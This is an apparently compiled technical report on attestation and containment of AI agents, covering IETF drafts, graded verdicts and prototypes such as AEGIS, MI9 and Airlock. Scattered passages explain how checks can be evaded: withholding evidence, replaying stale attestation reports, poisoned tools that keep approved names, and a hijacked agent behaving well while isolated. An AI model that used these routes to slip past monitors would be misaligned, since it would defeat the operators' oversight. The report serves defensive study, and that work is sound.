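If the checks succeed, the relying party adds any claims that the type of machine implies. For example, a valid signature from an enclave implies genuine hardware. The relying party also removes claims that it doesn't accept from this verifier and claims that the machine cannot support. It then ignores any remaining claims that its policy doesn't use.

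The policy marks some claims as mandatory and some as disqualifying. The relying party admits the attester if every mandatory claim is affirming and no disqualifying claim is contraindicated. Otherwise, it refuses the attester. The next table shows how the tier of a single claim affects the decision when every other claim meets these conditions.

| Tier of the claim | If the claim is mandatory | If it is only disqualifying |
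|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Admit | Admit |
| Warning | Refuse | Admit |
| None, or missing | Refuse | Admit |
| Contraindicated | Refuse | Refuse |

Here, a warning counts as a failure on a mandatory claim and as a pass on any other, so it has no action of its own. A missing verdict counts the same way in both cases.

An attacker can exploit this by withholding evidence. Suppose the executables claim is disqualifying but not mandatory for the document archive, and the attacker has loaded a program that would receive a value of 96. If the attacker can stop the evidence about programs from reaching the verifier, the claim moves to the none tier and the archive admits the agent. The archive's owner could make the claim mandatory, but the archive would then also refuse every agent with a warning on that claim. An owner may reasonably want to accept a warning but refuse a missing result, which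 the mandatory and disqualifying labels cannot express. The owner can still write that rule separately, because the vector contains the values.

Voit and colleagues offer the procedure as "a reasonable process", not a requirement, and a policy can reintroduce grading elsewhere. The relying party decides separately for each context, meaning a protected part of its system, such as an isolated section of a network. If the contexts have different mandatory claims, an agent with warnings may enter one but not another. The draft also lists connection policies, such as rate limits, as actions a relying party can take. It doesn't tie rate limits to warnings, so an owner who wants to slow down every agent with a warning has to add that rule.

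All these actions apply to an attester requesting a connection. The draft provides for new appraisals after events such as a software update or a restart, and a relying party can decide again when the attester re-authenticates. The draft defines no response that suspends or terminates an agent partway through a task.

### One result under two policies

Suppose the verifier reports four claims about the invoice agent: its hardware is genuine, its identity is recognised, its configuration has a known vulnerability, and the currency converter from Friday is still unregistered. The archive has a lenient policy for reading documents, and the payment service has a strict one.

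| Claim | Value | Tier | Read-only policy | Payment policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hardware | 2 | Affirming | Mandatory, met | Mandatory, met |
| instance-identity | 2 | Affirming | Mandatory, met | Mandatory, met |
| configuration | 32 | Warning | Disqualifying, not triggered | Mandatory, not met |
| executables | 33 | Warning | Disqualifying, not triggered | Mandatory, not met |
| **Decision** | | | **Admit** | **Refuse** |

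The agent can read documents but cannot send payments. The company imposes this restriction with two allow-or-refuse rules and no special response to a warning.

If the developer now registers the converter and the verifier reports 2 for executables, the payment service still refuses the agent because of the configuration. A policy that used the individual values could be more precise. Many machines run software with a published flaw, so the owner might allow small payments when configuration is rated 32 but none when executables are rated 33.

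If the verifier instead malfunctions while examining the programs and reports −1 for executables, both decisions in the table stay the same. That is probably sensible for the morning's work, but the company should repair the verifier rather than investigate the agent. If the verifier reports 96, the archive refuses the agent too.

The safety of the read-only policy depends on which documents it exposes. If the archive holds supplier records worth stealing, its owner may need stricter mandatory claims than read-only access would seem to require.

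### An older scheme with a quarantine

Standards for admitting laptops to office networks give the case between passing and failing its own action. *PA-TNC* (RFC 5792; Sangster and Narayan, 2010) defines a graded result for each part of a computer that a server checks, such as antivirus software: compliant, a minor difference from policy, a significant difference, an error, or too little information. The companion standard *PB-TNC* (RFC 5793; Sahita, Hanna and colleagues, 2010) defines a recommendation to allow, quarantine or deny access. A quarantined laptop gets partial access, which might be just enough to download the updates it lacks.

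AR4SI does not include a recommended action. This makes sense if one result goes to several services with different stakes, but each owner then has to design a middle action. Designing one is harder for an AI agent than for a laptop, because a quarantined laptop can often install the missing update itself, while nobody should let a suspect agent approve its own unregistered tool.

### One status for the whole agent

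Software also needs a way to send the vector. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a signed message for this purpose, the EAT Attestation Result (EAR). EAT stands for Entity Attestation Token, an IETF format for signed statements about a device. An EAR identifies the verifier's software and the time of issue. It may include an expiry time, after which no relying party may accept it. It contains a separate appraisal for each attester, because one agent may depend on several, such as a machine and the isolated environment running on it. The verifier can add the original evidence and the names of the policies it applied, so that an auditor can reconstruct how it reached the result.

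Each appraisal has a status, which is one of AR4SI's four tiers and can be no better than the worst claim in the vector. The message can also include an overall status for all the attesters, which can be no better than the worst individual status. These are only upper limits, so a verifier can report a worse status than the claims require. For the vector in the example, the best permitted status is a warning.

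The worst-part rule is better than an average, which would let genuine hardware and encrypted storage make up for a malicious program even though they don't make it safe. With this rule, a relying party that reads only the status at least learns that something is wrong.

However, the status alone doesn't show what is wrong. The archive admitted the invoice agent because the vector showed sound hardware and a recognised identity. The status would be the same if the hardware had the known vulnerability and everything else were sound. An agent with one warning and an agent with five would also get the same status, even if the five warnings were independent and together made a compromise very likely.

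The rule also produces more warnings as the number of parts grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim about a sound agent has an independent 2% chance of a harmless warning. An agent with eight claims would then have a warning status about 15% of the time. An agent with five attesters and eight claims per attester would have an overall warning status about 55% of the time, and the relying party would either learn to ignore the warnings or often refuse sound agents.

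Fossati and colleagues require the verifier to include the full vector unless the recipient asks it not to. They recommend against asking, because omitting the vector lowers the quality of the result.

The rule also doesn't state where "none" ranks, which is a less obvious problem. In one of the draft's examples, an attester has an affirming status although its vector contains only an identity claim. Fossati and colleagues explain that the verifier may not have had the reference values for that attester's programs, in which case somebody else, typically the relying party, has to complete the appraisal. In another example, an attester with four affirming claims has a status of "none".

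Project Veraison, an open-source project that builds verifiers, has written software for an earlier version of the format. According to its documentation, *Package ear*, the function that updates the status skips every claim in the none tier. Because −1 belongs to that tier, a verifier that malfunctioned while examining the programs could still report an affirming status if the other claims were sound, even though the documentation defines that status as a fully successful appraisal. An affirming status therefore doesn't show that the verifier checked everything, so a relying party has to confirm that each claim it needs is present in the vector.

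A developer who copied the sample code without adding to it would turn the graded result back into a binary one. The sample policy from Fossati and colleagues tests whether the status is affirming, with a comment inviting the developer to add conditions on the vector. The example in *Package ear* also separates affirming from every other status. If the archive's developer copied either test unchanged, the invoice agent would lose its read access along with its power to make payments.

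### Two unfinished drafts

RFC 5792 and RFC 5793 are published standards, but AR4SI and EAR are still drafts. An IETF draft expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. Version 9 of AR4SI, by Voit and colleagues, expired in February 2026, and version 10 did not follow until May. Version 10 is due to expire on 19 November 2026, and version 4 of EAR, also from May, on 27 November.

The IETF working group's mailing list (2026) shows no successor to either version between 30 September and 16 October. The draft by Fossati and colleagues remains active, with a note that it is waiting for an unnamed document it refers to. That document can no longer be the standard wrapper for attestation messages, which the IETF published as RFC 9999 in July. AR4SI is more likely, since EAR takes its tiers and its vector from it.

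The security section in version 10 of AR4SI contains only placeholder text, and EAR's contains only a reminder to write it. Those sections would normally address an attacker who withholds evidence to turn a contraindicated claim into a missing one. The drafts also have smaller problems, such as a passage in AR4SI that allows a vector with no claims when the formal definition requires at least one.

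Fossati and colleagues list three software libraries from Project Veraison, one at the alpha stage and two at pre-alpha, and add that nobody has checked these descriptions. The libraries show that programs can create and read the messages. Neither draft reports a trial in which relying parties used the tiers, so the drafts offer no evidence that a warning leads to better decisions than a plain refusal.

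Their examples are also security chips, enclaves and virtual machines rather than AI agents. The technical questions about attesting agents are still open enough that in July 2026 participants in the IETF working group scheduled a side meeting on them.

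## Which checks on an AI agent should be pass-or-fail

The drafts let a verifier report a warning, but its owner must decide which checks can produce one. That decision depends on how certain it is that something differs from the approved state and how harmful the difference is. The two are easy to confuse because a precise measurement feels like a serious finding. For example, a mismatched hash leaves almost no doubt that a file has changed, but it doesn't show why.

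A check should be pass-or-fail if every difference it detects calls for the same response. It should also be pass-or-fail if some differences call for a milder response but the check can't identify them, because it would then have no basis for assigning a middle grade.

### Seven checks

| Check | Certainty of a difference | Possible harm | Suitable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and key status | Near total | Severe, because somebody else may be sending the requests | Pass or fail |
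| Model identity | Near total for a hash, lower for a model known only by name | Severe, because any behaviour may change | Pass or fail |
| System-prompt hash | Near total | Anything from none to severe | Pass or fail, with a quick way to register harmless edits |
| Tool code | Near total, if the check covers the code itself | Depends on what the tool can reach | Pass or fail for each tool |
| Host environment | High for the parts measured | Slight for a missing patch, severe for a hostile program | Graded, with some firm failures |
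| Freshness of evidence | Near total | Unknown | No verdict if late, fail if replayed |
| Observed behaviour | Near total for a broken limit, low for an odd pattern | Depends on the action | Pass or fail for limits, graded for patterns |

Signature checks should be pass-or-fail because a signature either verifies or doesn't, and a company gains nothing by accepting one that fails. Damage in transit can make a valid signature fail, but the agent can send the request again. A revoked key should also fail, because somebody has already decided that no one should trust it. An expired certificate is probably a forgotten renewal, but it should still fail because renewal is easy and the check can't distinguish a late renewal from a thief using an old certificate. When Nguyen and Husain tested expired certificates, the language models refused 54% of the requests on their own, while a date check stopped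 all of them.

A company that runs its own model can hash the model file, and any mismatch should fail the check. For companies that rent a model over the internet and have no file to hash, *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) suggests that the verifier match the model's identifier against a statement from its provider. A pass then means only that the provider vouches for the identifier.

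A hash of the system prompt shows whether the prompt has changed, but not by how much. Correcting a comma changes the hash as completely as adding an order to pay a new supplier. Comparing the two texts would distinguish these edits, but that is a separate and slower check. It makes sense to fail the agent when the hash doesn't match, then compare the texts to decide whether to register the new version. If the prompt includes today's date, the company should hash only the fixed part, or the agent will fail whenever the date changes.

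Tool checks are also exact, but a company can respond to them one tool at a time. If the currency converter isn't on the approved list, the company can block it and let the agent go on reading invoices. How exact a tool check is depends on what it compares. Nguyen and Husain's prototype identifies its one designated tool by module and function name, so a poisoned version that kept both names would presumably pass.

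The host environment has many parts, and their faults vary widely. A warning is reasonable for a missing patch, because refusing every machine with a known vulnerability might leave the company with no machines. But a false claim to be a genuine enclave should fail outright, and so should a program that the policy forbids.

A late report should produce no verdict, and the company should ask for another. A report that answers an earlier challenge is more suspicious. Software might have re-sent an old message, but an attacker could also reuse a clean report to hide that the agent has since changed. The verifier should reject the report and demand a new one.

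Observed behaviour needs both binary and graded verdicts. A payment above the invoice agent's limit breaks a rule whatever the reason, so the payment service should refuse it, whereas a burst of file reading only suggests that the agent may be compromised. Even an exact rule covers only the actions it describes. Nguyen and Husain's rule against writing to another organisation's records raised the share of such attacks stopped from 16% to 71%, and their rule against processing a transaction twice raised the share for that attack from 15% to 75%. The second rule looks for the transaction's ID, which some models left out. Following the rules is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, though breaking one is strong evidence of a problem.

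### Refusing every mismatch

Nguyen and Husain's component check is binary. It runs just before the prototype calls the agent's language model, and if any component differs from the approved version, the prototype rejects the request without sending it to the model. Earlier checks cover the sender's key and certificate, and later ones cover each database read or write.

The component check stopped every model swap and every edited prompt, and it raised the share of poisoned-tool attacks stopped from 81% to 100%. With all the blocking checks on, the prototype stopped 84% of attacks, compared with 43% without them. Nguyen and Husain inferred some of the results behind both totals from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, the figures were 80% with the checks and 40% without.

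The agents completed 92% of ordinary tasks with the full system and 91% without it, so the system hardly affected normal work. But the six ordinary tasks were routine requests within and between offices, and none tested an agent with a harmless change that somebody had forgotten to register. The results therefore don't show how much strict refusal would disrupt work when the component check rejects a sound agent.

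Suppose a company runs 50 agents, updates each one four times a month, and forgets to register one update in twenty. It will refuse ten sound agents a month. If an attacker alters one agent a year, there will be 120 false refusals for every correct one.

A middle grade wouldn't help, because the hash can't distinguish the 120 from the one. It is better to reduce the number of innocent mismatches, for example by having the software that releases each update record the new hash automatically. That software then becomes a target, because an attacker who controls it can register a malicious version. A false refusal is also less disruptive before a task than during one. A developer can register the update and resend the request, but an agent stopped halfway through a batch may leave some suppliers paid and others not. The verdict can be binary in both cases, but when a check fails during a task,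 the company should suspend the agent and keep its state rather than terminate it.

The tests also ran the whole federation of organisations as one program, in which the component check made simple comparisons without signed reports. Nguyen and Husain's released software package does use signed reports, but the attack results don't come from it. The simulation checks components only once, at the first agent a request reaches. If that agent passes the task to a second one, nothing checks whether the second is running its approved model. In a real deployment, each agent would need its own check before it acted.

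### Permission and platform as separate verdicts

A component check can't show whether anyone authorised the agent to make a particular payment. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes reporting the component check and the authorisation separately. Sokolov starts with a signed record of what the agent did, who or what authorised it, and the outcome. Because the agent's own software writes this record, Sokolov ties it to a signed measurement from a security chip in the machine.

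The record and the company's policy determine whether the action was authorised or unauthorised. If the record is too incomplete or ambiguous to tell, the verdict is indeterminate. The platform is attested if its measurement matches the reference values, contested if it doesn't, and expired if the evidence is too old or relies on something that has lapsed, such as a signing key.

Sokolov doesn't assign responses to the nine combinations. For the invoice agent asking to send a payment, reasonable ones would be:

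| | Attested | Contested | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | Pay | Hold the payment, suspend the agent and look for an unregistered change | Hold the payment and request new evidence |
| **Unauthorised** | Refuse the payment and examine what the agent has been reading | Refuse the payment, terminate the agent and revoke its keys | Refuse the payment and restrict the agent until new evidence arrives |
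| **Indeterminate** | Hold the payment and ask a clerk to confirm it | Hold the payment, suspend the agent and look for an unregistered change | Hold the payment and request new evidence and a complete record |

The payment decision is binary because only one combination releases the money. The combinations differ in what happens to the agent and who has to respond.

An authorised payment from an attested platform can go ahead. If the platform is attested but the payment is unauthorised, the approved agent is requesting a payment it isn't allowed to make. The cause could be hidden instructions in an invoice or an expired approval, and replacing the model would fix neither. If it is merely unclear whether the payment is authorised, a clerk can check in a minute, and there is no reason to interfere with the agent.

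On a contested platform, the company should confirm the permission directly with the person who supposedly gave it, whether the payment appears authorised or indeterminate, because the agent's software wrote the record and may itself have changed. An unauthorised payment from a contested platform is worse, because there are two kinds of evidence of a compromise. Termination is then reasonable unless a single innocent cause, such as a botched update, explains both.

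Expired evidence mostly calls for a new measurement. If the agent has also made an unauthorised request, the company is justified in restricting it until that measurement is done, because the request is already one reason to worry and the expired evidence can no longer rule out another. If the company can't tell whether the request was authorised, it needs to ask for that information as well as a new measurement.

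The vocabulary has two gaps. First, Sokolov maps both warnings and contraindicated results to "contested" when they contradict the reference values, so the forgotten currency converter and a known piece of malware could get the same label. Second, no platform term covers AR4SI's none tier, which Sokolov describes as inconclusive. If the verifier crashes, the evidence is neither mismatched nor out of date, so a company would need a fourth column for "no verdict".

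Sokolov tested three of the nine combinations, all with an authorised action. The system reported "attested" for a good measurement, "contested" after a change to the value standing in for the model, and "expired" for an old measurement sent in reply to a new challenge. It also rejected a record with a forged outcome. The security chip was a software emulation and the verifier a minimal substitute, so the experiment shows that a program can produce the three platform terms, but it doesn't test whether those terms help anyone make a better decision.

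### Draft claims for agents

Two IETF drafts would give verifiers a standard way to describe an agent. Messous and colleagues define claims for a hash of the model's weights and structure, the training dataset, the policy on inputs, the agent's capabilities and the addresses it may contact. They leave prompts and tools for possible later extensions, so the draft doesn't yet cover the edited system prompts in Nguyen and Husain's tests. The list of permitted addresses doesn't show which addresses the agent has contacted.

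An agent may use several models, and each can have its own set of claims. If one set fails its check, Messous and colleagues require the verifier to reject the whole attestation unless the policy explicitly permits partial trust, for example in a non-critical auxiliary model. This is a sensible default. The invoice agent could probably manage without the model that reads company logos, but somebody has to decide whether to allow that before the model fails.

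The second draft, Sokolov's *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (2026), defines claims that tie an individual action to its authorisation, its outcome and the evidence about the machine. In one example, an agent is allowed to pay a named supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. If the agent reuses a payment's identifier, the payment is unauthorised, but the machine can still pass every check. Sokolov therefore keeps the authorisation decision out of the AR4SI tiers.

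Sokolov also asks developers to publish test cases that state which layer should reject each faulty input, because a single true-or-false result isn't enough to find out why two verifiers disagree. In an experiment with Project Veraison's verifier, when a measurement didn't match its reference value, the verifier gave the executables claim a 33, which is a warning, but marked the whole appraisal contraindicated, which is a failure. Two relying parties could therefore reach different verdicts on the same appraisal if one read only the claim and the other read only the status.

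Both documents are individual submissions that no working group has adopted. The version by Messous and colleagues is from February 2026 and was due to expire on 27 August. Sokolov's version is from 31 August and expires on 4 March 2027.

### Scores and firm rules

A company might combine several checks into one score, as Daon Technology's patent document *Methods and systems for maintaining behavioral integrity of autonomous artificial intelligence agents* describes. One part of the score measures how closely the agent's behaviour resembles its past behaviour, such as its usual sequence of tools and the time between calls. The other measures how well the attested components match their expected values. If the combined score misses a threshold, the system reduces the agent's powers, for example by letting it draft emails but not send them.

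Suppose behaviour and attestation have equal weight and the threshold is 0.7. The invoice agent behaves perfectly and scores 1.0 for behaviour. Its system prompt is intact but somebody has replaced its model, so it passes one of two component checks and scores 0.5 for attestation. The total is 0.75, which is above the threshold, so the agent keeps all its powers.

Raising the threshold to 0.8 would catch this agent, but it would also catch a sound one with perfect components and a behaviour score of 0.5 during quarterly reconciliation. Both agents have a total of 0.75, so no threshold can separate them.

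Counting good behaviour as evidence against a substitution is a mistake unless substituted models usually behave worse. The replacement model in Nguyen and Husain's simulation did its job normally, so normal behaviour was about as likely with the substitution as without it, and should not have changed the odds of a substitution.

Scores work better than pass-or-fail checks for soft warning indicators. If the indicators are independent and each point stands for a fixed multiple of the odds, adding points multiplies the odds. A firm failure should be handled separately from the score. Daon Technology partly allows for this, because a failed attestation may trigger a restriction on its own. The restriction can end after, for example, three consecutive five-minute intervals with a good enough score, but this is a weak test because the agent is still restricted during those intervals.

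Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, a tool that tests whether an agent keeps to the abilities it advertises and treats some violations as firm failures and others as partial ones. For a weather agent, AgentTrust generates ordinary weather questions, unrelated requests such as booking a meeting, and near misses such as asking how much snow fell in Boston last winter. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 1, and a log records which tools the agent used.

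| What the log shows | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| No violation | The grade for the answer stands |
| A declared tool, used for a request outside the agent's scope | The grade is halved |
| No tool used where the agent should have used one | The grade becomes zero |
| An undeclared tool | The agent's whole trust score becomes zero |
| A tool that returned an error | The test doesn't count |

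The rule on undeclared tools catches an agent that uses one and then politely refuses the request, even though the text alone would earn a high grade. Leaving out tool errors is also sensible, because a broken weather service is not evidence about the agent's integrity.

The penalties don't always match the harm, though. AgentTrust penalises a weather agent that answers from memory more than an agent that uses a powerful tool outside its scope, even though the weather agent may be useless but is probably less dangerous. The firm rule also depends partly on a language model's judgement of whether a tool fits the agent's declared skills. If the model wrongly judged a tool to be undeclared in 1% of independent decisions, a sound agent would have about a 40% chance of getting a zero over 50 decisions. Red Hat acknowledges that the judging model may share the agent's weaknesses. A firm rule needs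 a measurement that is rarely wrong, such as a comparison with an explicit list of approved tools.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) takes the rule against offsetting further. It evaluates actions that language models recommend to operators of industrial plants. Each recommendation must pass five gates: a complete record, valid evidence, enough understanding of the hazard, a permitted action and acceptable physical consequences. Only recommendations that pass all five get an overall score, a weighted average used to compare them.

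The action's admissibility counts for 20% of that average. Without the gates, an unauthorised action could score zero on admissibility and full marks on the rest, and still get 0.80 overall.

When an agent fails a pass-or-fail check, marking it "ineligible" is safer than giving it a zero, because averaging can hide a zero. If an agent scores 0.9 on six days and zero on the seventh, its weekly average is 0.77, which would pass a threshold of 0.7. "Ineligible" can't be averaged, so the failure stays visible.

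Misra and colleagues report every failed check as well as the first one, so a strict gate can still show the details. They also count recommendations to verify, hold or escalate as valid actions when the evidence is poor. But they report no language model results, and the two plant profiles, for a chemical reactor and a distillation column, come from the same project. ADMITBench shows how to write a rule against offsetting but doesn't measure how well the rule works.

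### Passes that mislead

A firm rule can also fail because the check behind it compares less than its owner thinks. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, describes one of the project's sample schemes, in which the verifier checked the signature and measurements in a security chip's report but never compared the report's random number with the one it had sent. An attacker could therefore record a good report, change the machine and resend the old report, and the verifier would still return an affirming result.

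The result even included the random number for the current session, so a reader could easily assume the verifier had made the comparison. Sokolov found the same omission in the source code of a second scheme for security chips. Three schemes for other kinds of hardware did make the comparison.

The evidence for the original fault comes mainly from the source code, because Sokolov's run on the unmodified software, described in the draft on action evidence, included no replay. There is more direct evidence for the repair. After Sokolov added a line that exposed the signed number and a policy that compared it with the expected one, the verifier accepted a report in the session it belonged to and rejected the identical report in a later session. Sokolov notified the project in June 2026. In July a contributor proposed a change that exposes the number and adds tests for replays, but leaves out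 the comparison policy. Anyone relying on such a verifier should test whether it rejects an old report.

A check can also work perfectly and still leave the important question unanswered. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* reports tests of the enclave system that proves a safety filter ran. The proof exposed all three kinds of tampering tested: an altered line in the filter's code, an altered byte in the signed document and an altered answer. Running inside the enclave increased response times by 34% on average, which is tolerable for a chatbot.

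But the filters sometimes misjudge content. Their code is also public, so a dishonest developer can practise until a harmful answer gets through, and that answer would come with a genuine proof. A flaw in the public wrapper might also let the private agent inside avoid the filter. One suggested precaution is to accept only text prompts from the developer, not executable code. If the invoice agent came with such a proof, the company could record a pass for running the approved filter, but it would still have to check the payments.

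## Prototypes that tie severity grades to containment actions

AEGIS, the behavioural attestation system that Li and colleagues built at Texas Tech University and NVIDIA, matches four grades of violation to four actions.

### From a task to an action in AEGIS

The process starts with the profile that limits what an agent may do. The profile can also limit running time, memory and the exchange of data with other agents. A user can write it, adapt a template for a common kind of job, or let a language model draft it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and links it to the job's number in Slurm, the program that schedules work on the cluster, so an attacker can't substitute a looser one.

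While the agent works, a probe in the core of the operating system records its system calls, the requests a program makes to open, read or write a file, connect to an address, send data or start another program. This record doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did, but it is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the operating system. AEGIS signs the evidence every second and sends it to a central verifier.

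The verifier checks the evidence against the profile and tracks activity across the whole cluster. It raises an alert if one agent writes to a location that another soon reads from, because two hijacked agents could pass data that way while each looked harmless. It then issues one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Action | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | Everything in its profile |
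| Minor violation | Throttle its processor time and memory | Everything, but more slowly |
| Moderate violation | Remove its access to shared files | Use the network, and send out what it has already read |
| Severe violation | Suspend the job | Nothing until somebody resumes it |
| Critical violation | Terminate the job and revoke its credentials | Nothing |

These grades rank how serious a violation is, not how likely it is that the agent has been compromised. A minor violation is still a definite breach of a limit, and it can be strong evidence of a compromise. Suppose the invoice agent sends 60 bytes to an address outside its profile. The breach is tiny, but an uncompromised agent would have little reason to commit it. If the probability of a compromise is now above 28.6%, the company should terminate the agent under the first cost table rather than throttle it.

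Throttling is a weak defence against theft. The survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that rate limits reduce the impact of a compromised agent but cannot prevent a high-impact action. In tests by Li and colleagues, the median amount of data sent out before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the kind of attack. An agent with a tenth of its usual processor time could still send that much almost at once. Throttling makes more sense for an agent overloading a machine by accident.

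### What the AEGIS tests measured

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four attacks. The first two hid instructions in a shared data file or in a temporary folder that two users' jobs could both read. The third used a compromised tool, and in the fourth several agents cooperated to move data out. On a real machine, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds.

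The delay of about half a second mostly reflects the set-up, because the attacks began halfway through each one-second interval. The delay was 50 milliseconds with a 100-millisecond interval and 5 seconds with a 10-second interval. If an attack began just after a report, the delay would be almost the whole interval. Checking more often takes little processor time, since the verifier used about 0.04% of the processor with a one-second interval and 0.44% with a 100-millisecond interval. It may also be worthwhile, because an agent that can send 100 megabytes a second could send 50 megabytes in half a second.

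A separate simulation tested AEGIS with one specialised check switched off at a time: limits on data volume, detection of sensitive files, the search for covert channels, or a list of known injection patterns. Each time, detection fell from four attacks out of four to three, or 75%, because the attack that matched the missing check got through. A policy that only limited file paths caught none. The 75% reflects a test with one attack per check, so it is weak evidence of how AEGIS would handle a fifth kind of attack. The list of injection patterns is off by default, so the default settings would have missed one attack in this simulation.

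Six ordinary workflows, with 42 actions between them, raised no alerts. If the actions were independent, this result would be compatible with false alarms on up to about 7% of harmless actions, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 42 actions. At a 7% rate, an agent that took 42 actions a day would cause about three false alarms a day. But actions within a workflow are probably not independent. If each workflow counts as one observation, the result is compatible with false alarms in up to about 39% of workflows.

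None of these tests examined the link between severity grades and containment actions. Li and colleagues report whether AEGIS detected each attack and how quickly, but not whether each violation received the right grade. They give no rule for separating a moderate violation from a severe one. They also don't report how long the containment actions took, although they acknowledge that the attacker's window depends on that time as well as on the reporting interval. A system that terminated every agent on its first violation would have had the same detection results, and it would not have interrupted any of the harmless workflows, because none of them triggered an alert.

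### Four levels before termination in MI9

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework developed at Barclays, bases its response on both the violation and the kind of agent. It scores each agent from 0 to 3 on twelve criteria, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much the agent carries over between sessions). The total divided by 36 is the agent's agency-risk index. Cut-offs at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 separate four tiers, and agents in higher tiers get more monitoring and harsher containment for an equivalent violation.

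The invoice agent might score 4 for autonomy, 1 for adaptability and 3 for continuity. Its index would be 8/36, or 0.22, which puts it in the lowest tier even though it can send money. The index measures how independently an agent works, not what it can access. An appendix partly corrects this with an example of a separate context score that includes financial exposure and how hard it would be to recover from a mistake.

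The framework has four levels of containment:

1. The agent keeps working, with more monitoring and human checks on high-risk decisions.
2. The agent finishes its current task but cannot make new plans or change its goals until somebody has reviewed it.
3. The agent loses certain kinds of tool, or gets read-only versions of them.
4. The agent moves to an isolated environment, where its tool calls return realistic responses but have no outside effect.

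Wang and colleagues treat termination as a last resort for when these levels fail, because stopping a trading agent halfway can leave a bank exposed to price changes that the agent was about to hedge against.

Good behaviour in isolation is stronger evidence of integrity than good behaviour under ordinary restriction, because the isolated agent still appears to have all its powers. If the invoice agent is hijacked, it may try to send a fraudulent payment while isolated, when no money can leave. However, a hijacked agent that realised it was isolated could behave well until its release.

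Isolation can also leave work undone, which is the harm that makes termination dangerous. An isolated trading agent would proceed as if it had insured the bank's position when it hadn't. The invoice agent might record 30 suppliers as paid, and if the company then cleared the agent and restored its tools, those suppliers would go unpaid unless somebody corrected the records. Before releasing the agent, the company therefore needs to know which of its actions were simulated.

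The general formula in the appendix chooses the level with the highest probability given the agent's tier, its context and the company's policy. It has no term for losses, so it can't be used to find the level that would do the least harm. Treating higher-tier agents more severely makes sense if they can do more damage before the next check, but interrupting them may also cause the largest losses.

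Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the logs, and Flash scored the results.

| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry with policy rules | LangSmith with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.8% | 94.0% | 68.5% |
| Kinds of violation detected | 94.4% | 84.4% | 60.5% |
| Attempted violations stopped | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |

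Only the last row concerns containment. MI9 detected almost every violation but stopped 57.8% of them. That figure combines all four levels, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much legitimate work each level interrupted or how many violations immediate termination would have stopped. The other two systems are mainly monitoring tools, so their low scores don't show that graded responses work better than a single strong one. A language model produced the logs, so the interventions were simulated, and the figure doesn't measure the effect of restricting working agents.

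The paper's false-positive rate divides false alarms by all claimed detections. A company deciding whether to use the ladder would want to know how often a sound agent raises an alarm. The 362 scenarios that contained no attack could have provided an estimate.

Late evidence could also cause false violations, although Wang and colleagues say that events arriving outside the expected window can cause only missed ones. In their example, a transfer violates policy unless a manager approves it within 60 seconds. If the manager approved in time but the record arrived late, the system would presumably report a violation that hadn't happened.

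### Restrictions that reach subagents

If the invoice agent starts a second agent to search the supplier archive, taking away the first agent's permissions achieves little while the second can still use them. MI9 tracks which agent delegated what, so a restriction on a parent agent can extend to the subagents it started. A violation by a subagent can also lead to closer monitoring of its parent. Wang and colleagues describe these rules but don't test them separately.

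*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) limits permissions from the start by giving a subagent only those that both its parent and the administrator's policy allow. If the invoice agent may send payments of up to 500, its subagent can't send one of 600. A supervising program on each machine enforces this, and the agents never hold the credentials.

Permissions and data spread along different routes, though. If the invoice agent misreads an invoice and saves the wrong account number in a shared file, an agent that somebody else started may read the file and pay the wrong account without exceeding its permissions. A subagent of the invoice agent may never have opened the file. A restriction based on which agent started which would miss the agent making the payment and needlessly stop the subagent.

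Airlock therefore records what each agent reads. After an alert, it traces the faulty output forward to find which agents have used it and what they are about to do. Its default mode, full quarantine, pauses those agents and holds their outputs. A more selective mode looks for the least disruptive set of holds and withdrawn permissions that keeps the bad data away from protected actions, such as device commands. It accounts for how long each command takes to reach its machine, because a block must arrive before the action happens.

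### Comparing responses to the same alert

Zhan and colleagues compared several responses to identical faults. The table gives results for 54 test runs. A run counts as clean if no protected action based on the fault took place after the alert. The last column shows the median share of healthy work at risk that survived without having to be repeated.

| Response | Clean runs | Healthy work kept |
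|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty agent's direct outputs | 3 | 100% |
| Cut its future connections to other agents | 12 | 100% |
| Stop its whole team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop every task planned downstream of it | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Selective mode | 54 | 100% |

Stopping only the source usually failed because other agents had already read its output. Zhan and colleagues also tested Google's A2A framework, which lets agents from different systems work together. Cancelling only the faulty agent was clean in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything and both of Airlock's modes were clean in all 42, but cancelling everything saved none of the at-risk work, while Airlock's modes saved most or all of it. This is direct evidence that a targeted response can be as safe as complete termination and lose much less work.

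The advantage of the selective mode over full quarantine was less consistent. When agents spread the fault at a moderate rate, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. When they spread it as fast as the test allowed, full quarantine kept 54% of the work, while the selective mode kept all of it in each of ten runs. The selective mode sends about twice as many control messages as full quarantine, so full quarantine is probably the better default where faults spread slowly.

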